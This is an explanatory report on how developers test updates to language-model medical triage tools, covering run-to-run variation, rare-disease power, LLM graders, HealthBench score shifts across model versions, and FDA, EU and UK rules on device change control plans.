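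The same kind of edit helped on a wider set of cases. The researchers rewrote 60 vignettes from another study as everyday messages and gave them to six models. Accuracy was 84.4% when the models had to choose a letter and 78.7% when they answered freely. A developer who looked only at the average would welcome the extra line and could miss the loss of accuracy on asthma cases. Any edit to the instructions therefore creates a new candidate for release, which has to go through the whole test.

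The patient's wording can also affect a model's advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changed only the patient's gender or tone and reported that language models' triage advice changed more than physicians' did. A developer can write each test case in several ways, as long as the versions count as one patient.

### When the answer changes from run to run

*ALLMTS* (2026) ran several triage methods ten times on 50 scenarios. A language model with web search changed its answer at least once on 13 of them. The paper's own system, which makes the model work through a clinical guideline, was right on all ten runs in 47 scenarios. A simpler variant that only read the guideline was almost as consistent, but it was right on all ten runs in only 43 scenarios and wrong on all ten in one, so consistency across runs does not guarantee accuracy.

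Results sometimes vary little between runs. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, set the models' randomness low, sent each chatbot the same messages three times, and found near-perfect agreement in the urgency levels (a correlation of 0.97). Even setting randomness to zero does not guarantee consistent results; *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites work in which accuracy varied between runs of models configured to be deterministic.

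Every version must pass the ten textbook presentations of meningitis. In the example below, for each case, the current version fails to send the patient to emergency care in 2% of runs, and the candidate version fails in 10%.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True share of runs that miss the emergency | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of passing all ten cases, one run each | 82% | 35% |
| Expected misses, one run each | 0.2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
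| Expected misses, 20 runs each | 4 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

With one run per case, there is a 28% chance that both versions pass all ten cases, in which case the test shows no difference between them. With 20 runs per case, the expected gap between their failure rates is eight percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test will almost always detect the increase in failures.

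The rule that one failure blocks the release no longer works, because even the current version would have only a 2% chance of completing 200 runs without a failure. The developer has to set a maximum rate of dangerous answers instead, and confirming a low rate takes many runs. For example, ruling out a miss rate above 2% on a single case takes 149 runs without a miss.

Scoring each case by its most common answer would hide the problem again. If a model misses an emergency in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but a patient who uses the tool once still faces the 10% risk. The majority is the right score only if the tool itself runs the model three times and uses the majority answer. A tool could also use the most urgent of the three answers, which would cut misses to 0.1% in this example but cause more unnecessary referrals.

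These calculations concern ten fixed cases. To estimate the change for all patients with a condition, the developer needs a random sample and has to separate variation between runs from variation between cases. With *n* cases and *r* runs of each version per case, the standard error of the measured change is

√{[*V* + (*W*₁ + *W*₂) / *r*] / *n*}.

Here *V* is the variance of the true change from case to case, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two versions' run-to-run variances, averaged over the cases. If a version misses a case in *k* of its *r* runs, the estimate of its run-to-run variance on that case is *k*(*r* − *k*) / [*r*(*r* − 1)]. For example, three misses in ten runs give 21/90, or 0.23.

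The next table applies the formula to 100 emergencies. In both rows the miss rate rises from 2% to 10%.

| How the misses are spread | Standard error, 1 run per case | Standard error, 10 runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| Every case goes from 2% to 10% of runs | 3.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Eight more cases in 100 fail on every run | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

Extra runs help when most of the variation is between runs of the same case, but when most of it is between patients, only more patients will narrow the estimate. A developer can first run every case ten times, estimate both kinds of variation, and then decide whether to spend money on computing or on finding patients.

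Comparing the current version with itself also helps. Zhang and colleagues point out that two sets of answers from identical weights can score differently. If a model misses a case in 10% of runs, exactly one of two runs will miss it 18% of the time, even without an update.

Repeating a test can also confirm that a loss is real. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used three identical rounds to score how well models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes. GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7, so a single round could have been off by several points. The older GPT-5 mini scored between 78.3 and 81.8, well above all three of those scores.

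### Who grades the answers

When a tool replies in free text, a grader has to decide what it advised. Running the old and new versions ten times each on 100 cases would give clinicians 2,000 answers to read, so developers often use another language model as the grader.

Weilnhammer's group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort one-sentence advice into urgency levels. Its ratings barely changed when the group repeated the grading, but this tested only consistency. To check accuracy, two members of the group coded 240 pieces of advice without seeing the model's ratings or knowing which chatbot had written each piece. They agreed with the model on 81.6% and with each other on 82.6%, so the model was about as reliable as a second human coder.

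Overall agreement can be good even when there is a systematic problem in the answers that matter most. On four emergency vignettes, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that half of the free-text answers counted as under-triage, though all of those answers advised same-day care. The scale offered only "within 24–48 hours" or "emergency department now", and the graders had chosen the first. An update that changed "go to hospital now" to "be seen today" could therefore appear to cause many missed emergencies. The developer should decide in advance how to score same-day advice, and have clinicians check a separate sample of answers graded as dangerous and emergency cases graded as safe.

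A clinician who disagrees with a grader may actually disagree with the reference answer. A physician reviewed 24 mostly difficult answers without seeing the two model graders' verdicts, and the researchers followed up on 15. For all 15, the physician agreed with at least one grader about what the answer recommended. But the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the vignette's accepted range in only six. A clinician who checks a grader should first identify what the tool advised, then separately judge whether that advice was right.

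Changing the grader can make new scores incomparable with old ones, even if the new grader is well validated. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a model grades responses to 5,000 health conversations against criteria specific to each conversation. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, with Google's Gemma 4, which agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. Yet its scores for the model gpt-oss-120b were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full test, 11.6 higher on the hard questions and 6.4 lower on the criteria with physician consensus. Because the differences varied in size and direction, no single correction could have made the old and new scores comparable.

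OpenAI's published scores show how hard such a shift can be to interpret afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) gives that model 54.1% on HealthBench. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gives the same model 47.9%, before any adjustment for length. OpenAI had changed its implementation of the test and recomputed the older models' scores. But it also takes comparison scores from the latest version of each older model, and GPT-5.3 Instant's average answer had shrunk from 2,140 characters to 1,724. An outsider can't tell how much of the six-point fall came from changes to the test rather than the model.

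Longer answers can also score higher without being more useful, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now subtracts about three points on HealthBench for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers.

To distinguish changes in the tool from changes in the grader, a developer can store every answer and have one unchanged grader score the answers from both versions together, in random order and without labels showing which version produced them. Before switching graders, the developer can have the old and new graders score the same stored answers. Any difference in scores then comes from the graders.

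### Successive versions on medical tests

The May system card reports results for four successive models on the same version of HealthBench. It also covers HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' use. The scores below are adjusted for length.

| | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
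| HealthBench Professional | 37.6 | 35.7 | 32.9 | 38.4 |

The first update gained a point on the general test and lost almost two points on the clinicians' test. After the second update, the total loss on the clinicians' test was 4.7 points. Comparing a model with only the previous version understates this kind of cumulative decline. The fourth model recovered the loss.

In the March comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.3 points below its predecessor on HealthBench. It was 4.4 points better at asking for important missing information, but 10.1 points worse at asking for context before referring someone to care. For a triage tool, the 10.1-point drop could matter more than the change in the average score. OpenAI reported these results by type of behaviour, so they don't show which diseases the update affected.

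In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on all four HealthBench measures, with a gain of 15.6 points on the Professional test. It also did significantly worse than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, released the model, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would be harmed, but better scores on general health questions don't make up for the worse result on self-harm.

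GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a gain of 4.2 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional and no change on the consensus criteria, where both models scored 95.5. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is near the point where noise hides further progress. OpenAI first published a Professional score of 63.4 for Astra, according to Vellum, an AI software company. It later corrected the score to 64.7 because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

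An update that improves a language model's general performance may not improve its performance in medicine. In the launch figures that Vellum quotes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on a difficult general exam, up from 63.8% for Fable 5, but 56.6% on the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, down from 60.9%.

Weilnhammer and colleagues made the clearest comparison by urgency, using 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 at each of four levels. The table shows the change in percentage points from the older to the newer model.

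| Update | Accuracy, all levels | Sensitivity to emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |

Gemini fits the pattern of a higher average with worse emergency triage, but 3.6 points is only one vignette out of 28. That is too little to prove or rule out a regression, so it makes sense to run that vignette many times on both versions and write similar ones. Claude shows the opposite pattern, with better recognition of emergencies and lower overall accuracy. Across all 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. The models' stated confidence was high for all 23 missed emergencies, so it did not help identify the errors.

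A widely reported study of ChatGPT Health shows that an alarming error rate can come from very few cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 60 vignettes in 16 variants each. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. Fraile Navarro's group traced the emergency figure to 33 of 64 responses, all on variants of four vignettes about asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four original versions. Its advice was unstable across variants, but four vignettes are too few to establish how often it misses emergencies in general.

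Physicians' ratings are more favourable to recent updates. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a panel of physicians who compared answers from successive models with answers written by other physicians, across 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the older models and the physicians, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This is good evidence of overall improvement, though OpenAI ran the comparison itself and published no results for individual diseases.

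### Keeping the incumbent, and losing it

A developer can prevent many unplanned changes by pinning the model, which means requesting one exact version instead of a name that the supplier can redirect to a newer one. The developer also has to keep the same instructions, randomness and reasoning settings, any documents the model uses, and the program that reads its answers. In the psychiatric study, that program initially failed to extract the urgency level from nine answers that contained a valid one.

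A daily check can reveal a change that the supplier didn't announce. The 200 runs on the meningitis cases would work for this, as long as the alarm threshold accounts for daily testing. While the incumbent remains available, the developer can also run it silently beside the candidate and have clinicians review only the cases where the two disagree. After the release, the developer should keep the incumbent ready until the candidate has performed well in use.

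A supplier can still withdraw a pinned version. Weilnhammer's group ran its main tests in late March 2026. By mid-August, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were no longer available through the service the group used, so it couldn't repeat six missing trials. Five of the six were emergencies, and counting those five as under-triaged raises the overall under-triage rate from 5.5% to 6.7%.

A developer can prepare for the incumbent model's withdrawal by running it many times on the whole test set and storing every input, answer and grade. The developer can later run a candidate on the same cases and have a single grader score the old and new answers. The developer should also store the incumbent's answers to real patients, where consent and privacy rules allow it. The archive won't include the old model's answers to cases collected after its withdrawal, so if a candidate scores lower on those cases, the developer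 can't tell whether the model is worse or the cases are harder.

The contract with the supplier should therefore guarantee notice of a new version and keep the old one available alongside it long enough for the full test and a silent trial. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has proposed letting suppliers give it confidential information about their models, but that would not keep an old version available.

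If the candidate fails and the incumbent is no longer available, the developer can test another supplier's model or an open model on its own servers, which no supplier can switch off. It can also return to an earlier rule-based version. If the tool can use patients' answers to identify the groups on which the candidate failed, the developer can have it send those patients to a nurse. The developer needs to test each fallback while the incumbent still works, because a supplier's deadline leaves little time to build one.

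## What regulators ask of an update

A developer who has finished testing an update may still need a regulator's permission to release it. In the United States, the FDA authorises medical devices, including diagnostic software, by three main routes. A 510(k) clearance requires the developer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices.

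### When a change needs a new US submission

The developer of a 510(k) device has to submit it again if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. The rule for PMA devices is broader, covering almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes to a 510(k) device, the developer only has to keep a record. The developer therefore decides first whether the FDA needs to see an update. A developer who has measured only overall accuracy may not know that the update has made the tool worse at recognising a particular disease, such as lupus.

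A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a developer get permission for a series of updates at once. The developer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Later updates that follow the plan need no new submission, even if they are significant. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. Plans are optional, as officials stressed in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). If the agency and the developer can't agree on a plan, the FDA may authorise the device without one.

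A plan can cover only changes within the device's intended use. The 2024 text gives invented examples of changes that a plan would and would not cover:

| Device | Covered by its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
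| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

In the ventilator example, the plan listed the retraining, but the developer could not use the reference standard it had promised. A developer would probably face the same problem if its plan used one definition of heart failure and doctors then adopted another. Judging by the feeding tube example, a developer would probably need a new submission to add Still's disease to a symptom checker if its plan did not mention that change.

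The guidance is not binding, but a developer who departs from an authorised plan can break the law. The FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", and can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe the same three parts as the FDA. Their summary of the August 2025 version of the guidance, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, states that the developer has to carry out each update exactly as these parts prescribe. The last column of the table is an invented example for a symptom checker.

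| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether every user gets the same update | Retrain the ranking model twice a year for all users, with no new diseases or questions |
| Modification protocol | How the developer will collect data, retrain, test and release | Require non-inferiority on each of ten emergencies; have a clinician review any other disease with a net loss of three or more cases |
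| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Explain how retraining could harm recognition of rare diseases and how the clinician's review reduces that risk |

The protocol has to link each change to the test that supports it. The FDA suggests a table with a row for every planned change, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test. It also advises developers to list only a few changes, because each has to be specific enough to check.

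A plan can include updates that the software makes automatically as it learns from new data, or different updates for different hospitals. The FDA regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests limiting how much they can change the software. A developer will usually need a new submission to change the plan itself.

### Test data, criteria and failed tests

The FDA wants test data to be independent of the data used to build the model and generally to come from several other sites. The developer should explain how it will keep the test cases away from the people who train the model. If it plans to use the cases more than once, it should also explain how it will stop those people from learning too much about them. The agency doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer could propose an error budget or report only whether each version passed.

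The guidance sets no general limit on how much accuracy an update may lose. In the intensive-care example, the update has to reduce false alarms significantly and keep sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of "z%". The developer proposes the number and the FDA decides whether to accept it. In another example, software that highlights abnormalities on shoulder ultrasound scans has to improve both sensitivity and specificity. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published by an international group of regulators, says the criteria should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful".

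The FDA asks which "high-risk subpopulations and subgroups" the developer needs to evaluate. Its usual examples of patient characteristics are race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age. It also asks whether the developer will deliberately collect more cases of particular disease subtypes, but it does not say that each disease must pass its own test.

The developer should compare each new version with both the last version and the original to guard against bio-creep, in which small losses of accuracy add up over successive updates. Testing should also cover specifications that the update was not meant to change but might affect. For example, if a plan sets a minimum recall for lupus, an update aimed at Still's disease must also meet that minimum.

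The protection against gradual decline may have a gap. Once the FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate for other devices. If the developer also treats it as the "original" in its next plan, the comparison no longer includes small losses in accuracy from before that clearance. A developer can avoid this by continuing to test updates against the first version.

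If an update fails a test and the developer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and withhold the update. The developer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A batch of corrupted scans would presumably justify a repeat, but a bad result on a small subset of the test data presumably would not, even if it was due to chance.

The FDA also asks whether the developer can return users to the old version after release, and how the developer will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events. Such tracking matters for rare diseases, because a patient whose lupus goes unrecognised for another year may never appear in an adverse event report. The agency asks, too, whether the developer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell those patients if the result changes in a way that matters.

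### What the public can see

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must reach. Developers may leave out trade secrets.

The summary for SleepStageML, Beacon's software for identifying stages of sleep, shows how general this information can be. As quoted in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, it allows Beacon to change the model, the processing before and after it, and the check on signal quality "to achieve increased sleep staging performance". That wording sets no minimum improvement and no limit on losses in any group of patients. Citeline found even less detail about some other authorised plans.

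The plan the FDA reviewed may contain exact limits, but a doctor who reads only a description like this one can't tell whether an update could make the software worse for patients with a rare sleep disorder. The 80% minimums disclosed for Aidoc's triage tool are more informative.

### Guidance still to come

In January 2025, the FDA published a broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and on what to include in a submission. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), it was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalising it as one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending September 2027. The same list includes drafting guidance on generative AI.

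In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as triage tools built on language models. The paper contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Covington (2026) describes one possible way to judge risk, based on how strongly the software directs people towards an action and what would happen if its output were wrong. A tool that tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home would rate high on both.

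The paper also discusses a possible combination of benchmark tests and clinical confirmation before release, followed by monitoring in proportion to the risk, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. For an update, that monitoring would need to cover both the underlying language model and the developer's instructions.

Another idea is for the supplier of a language model to give the FDA information about it in a master file. This could help the FDA understand a model that the device developer can't inspect. Submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the developer would still have to show that its product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

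*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's page about the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and is "not intended to propose or implement policy changes". It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on October 19, 2026.

Until there is specific guidance, a plan for a tool built on another company's model will be hard to write, because it has to describe specific changes in advance and the developer may not know what the supplier will change. A plan could still permit a move from one pinned version to another after a fixed set of tests, if the FDA accepted that description as specific enough.

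### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, independent organisations called notified bodies certify most devices above the lowest risk class. A manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

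Some older products can stay on sale under transitional rules until December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the type of device. They lose that status if the manufacturer significantly changes their design or intended purpose. This rule stops manufacturers from using an old certificate for what is really a new device, but it also gives the maker of an older symptom checker a reason to postpone a large improvement.

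The EU's AI Act adds requirements for medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, the Act exempts changes that the developer specified in advance and the original assessment covered. This exemption resembles a US predetermined change control plan, but the separate rules for medical devices still apply.

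As passed in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest, so a developer should check which date is in force before planning a release.

Great Britain still bases its device rules on the older EU directives. Manufacturers of devices above the lowest risk class generally have to tell an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, about substantial changes to their quality system or product range. Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices* reports that the UK's regulator, the MHRA, has also agreed with the FDA and Health Canada on five principles for change control plans. These principles describe a good plan, but following them does not by itself let a developer skip an approval.

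A developer that sells in several countries can't assume that a plan authorised in one will be accepted in another. IMDRF warns that some regulators don't accept such plans, and that those that do may disagree about which changes need approval. Some may also refuse updates tailored to a single hospital. The developer may therefore have to maintain different versions for different countries and test each one.

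### Software outside device regulation

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software has to be for health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations and not rely mainly on it. It also can't analyse medical images or signals. A program that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor and explains why may be excluded, but one that analyses CT scans is not.

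Symptom checkers for patients don't fit this exclusion, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device rules against some of them. Under its 2022 policy on device software, these include programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The developer of such a program could, without asking the FDA, release an update that no longer recognises lupus. The policy describes simple checklists, so it doesn't settle how the agency would treat a tool that assigns urgency or holds a conversation.

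EU rules are stricter on paper. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into at least the second-lowest risk class, which requires assessment by a notified body. But in the EU, the UK and the US, regulation depends heavily on what the developer intends the product to do. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the device rules if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

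### Whether the rules would catch one rare disease

Suppose an authorised plan for a symptom checker requires an update's overall top-8 recall to be non-inferior to the original's on 5,000 cases, with a tolerance of two percentage points. Twenty of the cases are patients with lupus. The original lists lupus for 15 of them, and the update lists it for none. This reduces overall recall by only 0.3 points. If the update is otherwise as accurate as the original, and only one of the two versions lists the correct disease in 10% of cases, the update has about a 98% chance of passing the non-inferiority test.

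Comparing the update with every earlier version would not reveal the loss, because each comparison would use the same average. More sites and better separation of training and test data would make the average more reliable but would still hide the loss. The plan would detect the loss only if it set a separate requirement for lupus or, as in the example plan above, sent any disease with a net loss of three cases to a clinician.

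The FDA's guidance gives its reviewers grounds to ask for such a requirement, because they could treat lupus patients as a high-risk subgroup, or recognition of lupus as a specification that the update might affect. It is uncertain whether they would do so for one disease among 250, and the guidance does not oblige them to. The rules are more likely to work for a tool that detects a few named conditions, because the developer usually has to report performance on each.

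Even a separate requirement would not solve the shortage of cases. A regulator can require the developer to check the 20 lupus cases, but 20 cases are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

### Flexible or fixed criteria

The FDA has good reasons to be flexible. Devices differ in how much harm their errors do, so a single limit would be too loose for some and too strict for others. IMDRF argues that plans also free regulators' time for other reviews and let developers respond faster when a tool performs badly in use.

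But flexibility lets a developer propose the test its own product must pass. A developer under commercial pressure has reason to measure accuracy as an overall average and set a wide tolerance. Reviewers may not notice that a long submission omits a disease, and IMDRF acknowledges that plans make submissions more complex to review. Two companies with similar products could also have very different limits, and their customers would have no way to tell.

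Stricter rules could still allow a different tolerance for each device. A regulator could require each plan to list the conditions for which any loss of accuracy would be dangerous, the number of test cases for each, and the largest loss that could go undetected. Publishing the list would take little extra work, since the developer needs the figures anyway, and would reveal few trade secrets. A hospital could then see, for example, that the plan for a symptom checker includes 625 test cases for meningitis and 20 for lupus, and decide how far to rely on the next update for each condition.
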